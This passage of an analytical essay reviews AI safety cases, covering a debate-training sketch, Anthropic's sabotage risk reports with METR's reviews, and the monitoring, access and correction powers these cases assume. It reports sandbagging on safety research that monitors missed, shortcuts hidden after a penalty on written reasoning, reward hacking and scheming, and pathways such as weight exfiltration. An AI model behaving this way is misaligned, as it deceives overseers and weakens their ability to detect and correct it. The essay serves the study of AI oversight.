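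These were maths problems with definite answers, and debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to at most 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, since the developer keeps only the opening answer. However, the sketch calls for a game in which both debaters are honest, and in this experiment one set of weights played both roles. The developer would therefore deploy a model it had also rewarded for bluffing. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would also bluff in other work.

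Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that adding a critic usually improved accuracy but that selecting the critic's most persuasive arguments made no measurable difference. The improvement may therefore come from having a second opinion rather than from the equilibrium the theory describes. But in preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the first debater was no help. Arcadia's result is probably the weaker guide here, because Arcadia only picked the best of up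 to 20 attempts, which puts much less pressure on the judge than training does.

### Whether the agent stays honest

A model that reached the equilibrium in training might behave differently on new kinds of work, or might have been faking. For C2.3, Buhl and colleagues rely on *online training*, which continues while the agent is in use. Debates assess every answer and action, and the developer regularly retrains the agent with the same rewards as before. The evidence would have to show that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the agent.

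This makes correction authority part of the agent's normal operation. Someone must have the weights, the computing power to run and judge the debates, and the authority to keep changing the model, and must continue even when doing so is expensive or slows down research. The developer in the sketch can do this because it uses the agent internally. A customer who rents access to a model usually can't, and a developer can't do it for other people's copies of published weights. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular external verification that the developer is following the protocol (D4.3), and note that the developer may also need to show that the agent won't disable the training.

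Online training also makes the scope unusual. The other cases need to be replaced when the model changes substantially, but this one holds only if the model keeps changing. The same training might make the agent more capable, so it could do more harm with fewer errors (D4.1). The training that supports C2.3 could therefore undermine C1.2.

### How many errors the setting tolerates

C1.2 depends on a *low-stakes* setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before the next retraining. If an agent with a 1% error rate does 1,000 research tasks, and each error takes a day to fix, the developer should expect to lose only about ten days. But if the same agent makes a single decision about a power grid's control software, and a wrong decision would kill people, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that retraining can't undo. That is ten times the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues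 used as an example in 2024.

For research sabotage, the sketch assumes the agent needs some number of bad actions, $Z$, to succeed. Suppose a run has 200 actions and $Z$ is 10. With independent errors at a rate of 1%, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 25,000. But a scheming agent's errors wouldn't be independent. Over 100 runs, a 1% error rate allows 200 errors, which is enough to sabotage 20 runs if the agent concentrates them in those runs. The developer therefore needs to limit errors within each run, not just the average over all runs.

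The error rate would also have to be much lower than in current experiments. Kenton and colleagues' debate-trained model got about 25% of its maths problems wrong, a rate that would mean about 50 errors in 200 actions. Most were probably innocent mistakes, but Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if it had the worst possible result because they can't tell which ones would be harmful.

The sketch's extra safeguard is to debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If each debate missed a false result 10% of the time, three independent debates would all miss it only 0.1% of the time. The improvement would be much smaller if the judge tended to repeat the same mistake. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating across runs, but the agent might interfere with the reset, or its copies might act alike without communicating (D4.4).

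Correct answers can also do harm, because the agent might mislead people with statements that are technically true (D4.2). Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, gives the example of a model that systematically steers researchers away from a promising direction with answers that all look reasonable. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically how something similar could happen in a related debate protocol. A debater can shift each of its estimates slightly, within the permitted margin, and gradually convey information unrelated to the question while still winning. Their model concerns hidden information, not sabotage, but it shows that even a proof of C2.2 wouldn't establish that the agent is safe. Holland, Zhu and Xue propose checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but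 requires more work from the judge.

Buhl and colleagues' argument applies to low-stakes settings, but they say the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in such settings. They suggest having such a system propose many actions and applying this kind of training to the proposals before it carries any out. They also hope that the worst errors will be the ones that judges are most likely to catch. Neither idea comes with evidence yet, and they say they are far from confident in them.

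## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and METR's reviews

The debate sketch describes a system nobody has built, but Anthropic has published long arguments about Claude models that its staff and customers were already using. These arguments are the closest public examples of filled-in safety cases for deployed models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of them with access to unpublished material, which DeepMind's outside reviewers didn't have.

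### The 2024 sketches

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of how a developer might argue for the safety of a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. In the sketches, the developer can't rule out that the model could deliberately underperform on tests, mislead staff, or interfere with monitoring. Tests and monitoring are the usual evidence for safety, so the developer has to show that this evidence would be reliable even if the model tried to corrupt it.

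One sketch relies on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. While people use the model, the developer monitors its *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as deception. The developer ends any session in which the most worrying features appear, and withdraws the model if this happens more than a handful of times. To detect deliberate underperformance, the developer alters the internal activity so that the model treats either "this is a test" or "nobody is monitoring this" as true. A model that does much better when it treats "nobody is monitoring this" as true has probably been holding back. The developer checks the method on *model organisms*, models it has deliberately trained to misbehave.

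All the results in the sketch are hypothetical, and Anthropic thought none of the three sketches fully dealt with sabotage. Anthropic said a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but its first report on a real model did not include one.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In its October 2025 report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". Sabotage here means misaligned actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to the summary of *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by Bowman (2025), who co-wrote the report.

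Anthropic calls the document a "risk report", although the talk's title calls it a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they chose the term because they weren't arguing that the risk had reached a predetermined level. No release decision depended on the pilot either, since Anthropic had judged that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such an argument.

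The pilot has three main claims about the model:

- **Claim 1:** Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones that need more than tens of minutes of independent action.
- **Claim 2:** on complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- **Claim 3:** it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

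The remaining support comes from safeguards around the model, including monitoring, code review and ordinary security. Anthropic's claim for monitoring is modest. It reasons that detecting a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw or modify the model, so a saboteur would have to avoid notice almost every time. As in Clymer and colleagues' arithmetic, this works only if the company acts, and the word "could" does not commit Anthropic to acting.

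Claim 2 is probably the most important of the three. If Opus 4 could hide its reasoning, monitoring would catch less, and the tests behind Claim 3 would be less trustworthy.

Anthropic then considers nine pathways to harm, mostly inside the company. For each one, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. Claims 1 and 2 help against pathways that need difficult actions. Claim 3 helps against those that need many actions, because a model without stable goals wouldn't keep working toward the same end. None of the three claims helps much when a single easy action is enough. Anthropic therefore found that it was least able to rule out leaks of its confidential information, though this pathway was also the furthest from direct catastrophe.

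The side-claim that the nine pathways are enough is a little odd. Anthropic says it is claiming only that its evidence largely mitigates any pathway posing severe risks, which it calls "narrower" than arguing that its list is sufficient. But "any pathway" includes those nobody has thought of, so this claim seems to be broader.

The pilot is much clearer than DeepMind's case about when it stops applying. Anthropic lists about a dozen circumstances that would put its conclusion in doubt. They include a new model whose reasoning has improved by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress, and a new method that more than halves a model's failure rate on one of the sabotage tests. By these criteria, the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which were both already out when it appeared.

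### What METR found in the pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and that this conclusion extended to Opus 4.1. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, three significant and nine minor issues remained, none serious enough to change METR's overall view.

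Two of the three significant issues are about reasoning that leaves no written trace. Claim 2 covers complex tasks, but recognising a test or concealing a goal might be simple. Training could teach the model to do either without writing out its reasoning. The tests of the model's goals would then be less reliable than Anthropic thought, and monitors that read its reasoning would not detect either behaviour.

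Third, Anthropic didn't explain how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. If either is easier than Anthropic thinks, Claims 1 and 2 offer less protection against it. METR points out that current systems might manage such sabotage if a company took no precautions, so the difficulty rating has to depend on the precautions.

Some of the minor issues also weaken the evidence for Claim 3. Anthropic's auditors had found the hidden faults in model organisms, but METR noted that those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that the auditors would find rare or subtle ones.

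Anthropic and METR also disagreed about reward hacking. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught in training, which might have taught the model to cheat more discreetly. Anthropic argued that if this had happened, mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning would have fallen faster than cheating in its code, but the two fell together. METR replied that it isn't obvious how fast either should fall in a model that is learning to hide its cheating.

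METR therefore disagreed mainly with the claim that supports the other evidence. It still accepted the conclusion because Opus 4 had limited abilities and people had experience with similar models. That was reasonable for Opus 4, but the argument from limited abilities gets weaker with each new model.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic later promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed its threshold. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, shortly after the model's launch. The rating was again "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic had reorganised the argument to put the model's dispositions first:

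- **Claim 1:** any model that Anthropic trains by its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals.
- **Claim 2:** Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
- **Claim 3:** Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
- **Claim 4:** it has limited ability to reason without leaving a trace and to carry out complex long-term plans.

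Claim 1 is new as a separate claim and rests largely on experience. People had used earlier Claude models widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of dangerous goals, and Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't use this argument for every future model. The argument doesn't rule out a model that behaves well for months to avoid being caught. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because it would expect to see clumsier failures in other models first.

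Anthropic also argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward power-seeking. To check this, it had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every training environment from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power, and no score was above 18. This is weak evidence by itself, because it is unclear what a score of 18 means, and Opus 4.5's ratings would be unreliable if it had a dangerous goal.

The table compares the pathways in the two reports. The last two columns list protections that Anthropic rated moderate or strong, other than monitoring and the model's dispositions.

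| Pathway | Actions needed | Other protections, Opus 4 | Other protections, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly across many tasks | frequent, simple | little reliance on AI | none |
| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | rare, complex | none | none |
| Planting flaws in code for later models | rare, complex | standard security | standard security |
| Corrupting later models' training data | moderate on both | none | none |
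| Leaking company information | rare, simple | none | not listed |
| Escaping and operating independently | rare, complex | limited stakes, security of the weights, limited ability | limited stakes, high odds of detection |
| Running persistently inside the company without authorisation | moderately frequent, complex | limited ability | none |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | varied | limited scale and access | none |
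| Distorting decisions in major governments | frequent, moderately complex | limited scale and access | limited access |

Protections became fewer or narrower on five of the eight pathways that appear in both reports. Anthropic also lowered its rating of monitoring on two of the eight and raised it on none. Its rating of the model's dispositions stayed the same on all eight. So the later argument depends more on the evidence about the model's goals, the part METR had thought overconfident.

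The overall rating could still be right, because "very low" may cover a wide range and the evidence about the model's goals may have improved without changing grade. But the grades aren't defined by numbers, so a reader can't tell how many protections would have to weaken before "very low" became "low".

The row for other AI developers changed between the two reports. The pilot included the condition that no other major developer used a Claude model at scale, so such use would have cast doubt on that report. By February 2026, Anthropic expected some rival frontier developers to use Opus 4.6 "to a substantial degree", along with major governments, and the second report took this as given.

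### METR's reviews in 2026

METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions of the Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February and 3 March. It found that Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, with some exceptions. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR rated the sabotage risk low but urged deeper analysis. PulseAugur's summaries are machine-generated, so they are only a rough guide to METR's views. For the review of the March version, METR (2026) saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

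Anthropic then included sabotage in a broader Risk Report, also dated February 2026, and added a section on automated research and development (R&D), the risk that AI speeds up AI research dangerously. It also considered other models, including a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and a model for government use. Including these models makes the scope clearer, since some customers use models other than the one named on the cover.

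METR was more critical of the R&D section. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the section doesn't adequately support its conclusion. Under the usual burden of proof for a safety case, that would be enough to reject the argument, even though its conclusion could still be true. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the updated review.

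### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The summary of the June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 at first gave the risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body.

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating to "low" in August 2026. Its Risk Report from that month covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the change followed cybersecurity incidents, which a later section discusses. In a later system card, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

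Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating, since a company writing only to reassure people would have found reasons not to. But real incidents prompted the change. The pilot had allowed for something like this by including the condition that no model should pass an alignment audit and then attempt something unexpected and egregiously misaligned.

The August report also discusses an internal system called "Model 2", which Anthropic doesn't plan to release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Keeping the model private should prevent outsiders from misusing it, but does much less to prevent sabotage, because most of the pathways in the earlier reports involve Anthropic's own use of its models. A model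 that is better at research could be both more useful and more dangerous inside the company.

The report covers events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz says a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

### What access lets a reviewer establish

The reviewers of DeepMind's case could find gaps in its logic but had no way to discover that a stated fact was wrong, which METR sometimes could. During the pilot, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training hadn't put pressure on the model to keep certain things out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. No reader of the published report could have found this error. Anthropic then revised the report, and Bowman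 and colleagues say the exercise also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

METR's access still had large gaps. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Those estimates matter because Anthropic used the similarity between the models as evidence. METR also wanted to check the checklist answers against what employees believed, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. If one employee in ten knew of a serious misstatement and would mention it, an interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and METR would need 22 such interviews for a 90% chance. Volunteers may also differ from other staff. METR acknowledged that it had to take many claims on good faith and that a developer could have gamed the process.

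Confidentiality also limited what the public could learn. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's checklist answers. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes. METR checked every redaction in the report and told readers which ones mattered to its assessment. This is useful because readers who can't see the redacted text still know whether the conclusion depends on it.

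A reviewer can also make its own assessment instead of starting from the developer's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The reviewer can then choose which threats to consider and isn't confined to the company's list of pathways.

Evaluators have since gained closer access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement the company compares to that of resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an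 agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Someone working inside the company should be able to check claims about the model's surroundings that METR mostly had to accept in 2025, such as the claim that staff follow up on warnings. The agreed scopes at OpenAI may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see where a marked redaction is but can't tell which questions the assessor wasn't allowed to ask. Delays could also be a problem when a report goes out of date within months. Closer access still doesn't let the public check anything directly, so readers have to trust a reviewer who depends on the company for continued access.

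All this access is voluntary. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, a first for a major model, and gives no reason. The system card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. METR did test for risks from automated R&D, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's, but those tests don't replace a government institute's cyber tests.

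### Whether developers will write strong cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that developers probably won't produce strong safety cases when they matter most. Greenblatt put the chance that they produce a "high-assurance" case below 20%. Such a case might show, for example, that the company's total existential risk over its lifetime is below 0.25%. The estimate assumes that companies will build, within four years, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

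Greenblatt gives two main reasons. The developer would have to protect its model's weights from the most capable governments, which Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage in that time. It would also have to deal with scheming. In an optimistic scenario, which Greenblatt considers perhaps 15% likely, the evidence might bring the probability of scheming down to around 3%. Reaching 0.25% would take a further reduction of about 12-fold. Some of that could come from restricting what the AI can do, but Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that even a 10-fold reduction would be impossible or too burdensome for the company.

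Greenblatt also doubts that a company would stop if it couldn't make the case, because it would lose its place at the frontier during a long pause. Greenblatt wouldn't necessarily want it to stop, either, since a more responsible company could use its AI to reduce the risk from less responsible ones. That last point is much more controversial than the arithmetic, because almost any company could believe that it is the more responsible one.

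Anthropic's reports don't test the estimate, because they cover weaker models and weren't written to provide that level of assurance. They do fit Greenblatt's expectation about behaviour. When the rating rose in August, Anthropic held back Model 2 but, Axios reports, didn't slow development broadly.

Greenblatt also worries about motivated reasoning, and thinks that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgement because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, instead expected most of the benefit of writing one to come from clearer thinking. Clymer's example is a failure too rare to show up in testing, in which one copy of a model might turn against people and share with the other copies whatever persuaded it. Clymer came to see this as a serious problem by trying to work out how a comprehensive safety case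 could rule it out.

The pilot partly supports both of them. Writing it led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially, as Clymer would predict. But the error about training pressure emerged only after METR questioned an answer Anthropic had already given. If writers tend to persuade themselves, they need a reader who is trying to prove them wrong and has enough access to do it.

Greenblatt and Clymer disagree less about what companies should publish in the near term. Both prefer risk reports to safety cases. Clymer does so partly because safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development much more.

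## What the five cases assume about monitoring, access and the power to correct

A safety case or risk report helps an outsider only if they can tell whether it covers their situation. A *scope check* tests whether a situation falls within the scope of the case. The table applies nine scope checks to the five cases, counting Anthropic's reports as one. "Stated" means the published text contains an answer, whether or not it is well supported. The entries for Google DeepMind's case follow the findings of its outside reviewers.

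| Scope check | Cyber template | Misuse case | DeepMind's scheming case | Debate sketch | Anthropic's reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision supported | Stated: release | Stated: release and later restrictions | Partly: role in the release unclear | Partly: internal use, no decision named | Partly: no release depended on the pilot |
| Harm threshold | Partly: "unacceptable" risk, set elsewhere | Stated: a number to fill in | Absent: "severe harm" undefined | Partly: a limit on errors, not on harm | Partly: catastrophe, no limit on its probability |
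| System version and tools | Absent: left blank | Partly: safeguards but not tools | Partly: model but not tools | Stated: isolated agent in a data centre | Stated: named models and safeguards |
| Users and setting | Partly: attackers but not type of release | Stated: assistant on the developer's servers | Partly: "internal deployment" | Stated: research inside one company | Stated: internal and outside use |
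| Period of validity | Absent | Stated: one month ahead, renewed continuously | Partly: four months, informally | Partly: while retraining continues | Partly: a coverage date |
| Events that void the case | Partly: new threats | Stated: forecast risk above the threshold | Absent | Partly: implied by its defeaters | Stated: about a dozen in the pilot |
| Who monitors | Partly: developer, probably with others | Stated: developer and red team | Absent: "default" oversight | Partly: simulated judges, perhaps an outside verifier | Stated: automated monitors and staff |
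| Who has access | Partly: depends on whether weights are public | Stated: identified users | Absent: teams and permissions not given | Stated: staff only, no outside connection | Stated: staff, customers, rival developers, governments |
| Who can correct | Partly: developer, no deadline | Stated: developer, within a month | Absent | Partly: developer retrains, nobody named to stop it | Partly: the company "could" withdraw the model |

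None of the nine checks has a clear answer in all five cases. The harm threshold, the period of validity and the power to correct are stated least often, appearing only in the misuse case. These three are probably the most awkward for a real developer to state, because outsiders could hold the company to a number, a date or a duty to act. Clymer and colleagues could state all three because their developer is imaginary, but they give the threshold only as the letter $T$, and their one-month period of validity is a placeholder.

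DeepMind's case has results from a real model but doesn't fully answer any of the checks. Anthropic's reports also deal with a real system and answer five, so dealing with a real system doesn't explain why DeepMind's case falls short.

"Absent" is a more serious mark for a completed case than for a template, because the next author can fill in a template's missing details, while readers of a completed case can only guess at them. Goemans and colleagues deliberately left the details of the release open in their template. They say that an actual case should specify, for example, whether the release is staged or global and whether the weights are public. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes, for instance, that DeepMind's completed case doesn't say how many copies of the model are in use, how independently they may act, or what happens when DeepMind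 updates the model.

A vague threshold matters most to a user who can tolerate less harm than the developer had in mind. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), RobotCorp, an imaginary robot maker, wants to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The reviewers used a $1 billion limit for DeepMind's case, which is a hundred times higher, so even a perfect argument against billion-dollar disasters wouldn't show that RobotCorp's losses would stay below $10 million.

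Anthropic's risk reports show how quickly a stated scope can become outdated. METR points out that the February 2026 report makes claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It therefore didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already covered in a separate document when METR's updated review appeared in May. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the August report's cut-off date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5.

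DeepMind's reviewers warn that even a well-built case "degrades silently" as the system changes, and they suggest three remedies. A developer should list measurable events that trigger a reassessment, such as a jump in test scores. It should have a process for feeding near misses and odd behaviour back into the case. It should set explicit limits on the model version, the setting and the level of capability.

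### The same gaps in the wider literature

Other safety cases have similar gaps. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and structured safety arguments. At most 10% tied their claims to monitoring in operation and to actions someone would take in response.

The reviewers also counted about 40 studies that explicitly used tests, red-teaming or similar trials, and 17 that used data from real operation. Only 11 studies connect such operating data to both a claim and a response, so at least some of the 17 do not. That gap would be serious in the seven-day argument about novel cyberattacks, for example, because detecting an attack reduces the harm only if someone then takes the AI offline.

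Lee and colleagues found two other common faults. Safety-case authors often argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline is safe. They often omit how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence is, which makes the case hard to check after an update.

The 10% figure is a rough guide to current practice. Some of the 112 studies aren't about AI, and the reviewers included them for their general principles of safety argument. The list also dates from August 2025, before Anthropic's first sabotage report. But the five cases show much the same weakness, since only one specifies both who must correct the system and by when.

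Developers' safety frameworks don't appear to fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall doesn't depend on unsolved research.

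The details bear directly on the scope checks:

- **Harm threshold:** every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.
- **Monitoring for new threats:** most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. The cyber template's claim about novel attacks depends on exactly this kind of search.
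- **Power to correct:** most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.
- **Internal checks:** seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment appears in the text, not its quality or whether the company keeps it. A developer could have an excellent shutdown procedure that it has never published. But the misuse case cites the developer's procedural policies as its evidence that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month. A policy that only commits the company to "consider" acting can't support that claim.

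### How reliable the monitoring is

All five cases rely on someone noticing when a model misbehaves or people misuse it. Two findings from developers in late 2026 show that detection can fail even at companies with extensive monitoring.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research.

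The finding is most relevant to the first pathway in Anthropic's reports, bad safety research across many tasks, for which the Claude Opus 4.6 report relied mainly on monitoring and the model's dispositions. It shows that the behaviour can occur in a leading model and be hard to detect, though Anthropic's monitors might not miss it, since OpenAI's model and monitors are different.

Work that is merely poor could also get past the debate sketch's main safeguard, which rewards correct answers. Buhl and colleagues propose that a separately trained checker debate whether a finished paper is informative and whether it contains false claims. That might help, but the judge would need some idea of how informative the paper could have been.

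The second finding is from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed 61% fewer shortcuts there, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

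Such a loss of visibility could make a catastrophe much more likely. In the illustration from the 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, the chance that an attempt at catastrophe succeeds before anyone catches one is about 2% when monitors catch half of all attempts. If they catch only 5%, the same formula gives about 17%, even if the company still withdraws the model immediately after the first catch. Shortcuts and poor research are much less serious than attempts at catastrophe, so neither finding shows what share of such attempts monitors would catch. But the findings suggest that a developer shouldn't assume a high share without testing its monitors on behaviour the model has reason to hide.

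Anthropic has published more than most about how it monitors its own use of its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) separates asynchronous monitoring, which looks for problems after the model has acted, from measures that can block an action, such as isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. Finding a planted flaw a day later may be soon enough to correct it, because staff can remove it, but a day is probably too late if the model has copied its weights to an outside server.

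In the August report, Anthropic also grades its confidence in these measures. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the harm comes from misalignment it knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It lowers this to "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that pervades the model's behaviour. So Anthropic trusts its safeguards least where its other evidence about the model would also be most misleading. It offsets this by arguing separately that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely.

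Testing of the monitors has been limited. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview three days after publication to make clear that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The system can fail even if that component is strong, since an alert is useless if it reaches nobody or if staff dismiss it. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, so they were in no position to test the monitors themselves.

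### Exceptions to the access rules

The misuse case assumes that the safeguards stay in place as long as the model is in use. Clymer and colleagues consider whether outsiders might remove them, but not whether the developer might turn some of them off.

Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 133 million chats average roughly 400,000 a day. Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, and most presumably had no interest in weapons, so the risk per chat was probably lower. Even so, a red team that tested only the public version would have measured safeguards that contractors didn't face.

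A safety case needs to list everyone who has access to the model, including those who don't get it by the usual route. For each group, it needs to say which safeguards apply, which tools the model can use and whether anyone reviews the results. These details can change an assessment a great deal, because an assistant that only drafts text for a few researchers has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can change widely used software.

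DeepMind's argument depends on its oversight, so the argument can hold for one team and fail for another that uses the same model with less supervision. Stating who has access is therefore of limited use unless the developer also states who watches each group.

### Legal power and practical ability to correct a model

Each of the five cases names either the developer or no one as able to correct the system. Governments have also begun to gain powers to inspect, restrict or block models, which could help if a developer is unwilling to act.

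The European Union has the broadest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

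The Act's reach inside a company is less clear. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts model testing outside the law. If they are right, the Commission might have little say over some of the activities of most concern in the scheming and sabotage cases, where much of the danger arises before release.

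California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Stelling and colleagues explain that it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague. A developer that promised to shut a model down within seven days could be in violation on the eighth, but it would be very hard to fine if it had promised only to "consider" a shutdown.

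Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, legally requiring the companies to give them the kind of access that METR now has by agreement. Even without these laws, the US government disabled Claude Fable 5 for a time in June 2026.

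A legal power to stop a model doesn't guarantee the practical ability to do so:

| Situation | Who may order a correction | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model | developer, and in some places a regulator | developer |
| Customer builds a product on a hosted model | the same, and the customer for its own product | developer for the model, customer for the product |
| Developer has published the weights | developer for its own service, and in some places a regulator | each person who holds a copy |
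| Someone has stolen the weights | courts and police | whoever finds the copy |

Goemans and colleagues say that a case for a model with published weights may need more foresight, since the developer can't take the model back later. The European Commission could probably stop a company from selling access to such a model in Europe, and the threat of a fine might discourage the developer from publishing the next one, but neither would delete the copies on people's own computers. Legal powers over these models are fully effective only before publication, so a requirement for approval before release is much more valuable than a power of withdrawal.

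Speed is a problem even for hosted models. GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished the Zero Energy simulation in less than a day, and an ordinary investigation by a regulator would take longer. A regulator can set rules in advance and punish a developer afterwards, but in an emergency it depends on the developer's own staff, so practice is valuable. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers run drills in responding to a new jailbreak before release. A timed drill is better evidence for the one-month claim than a policy document, although staff might still respond more slowly to a real emergency.

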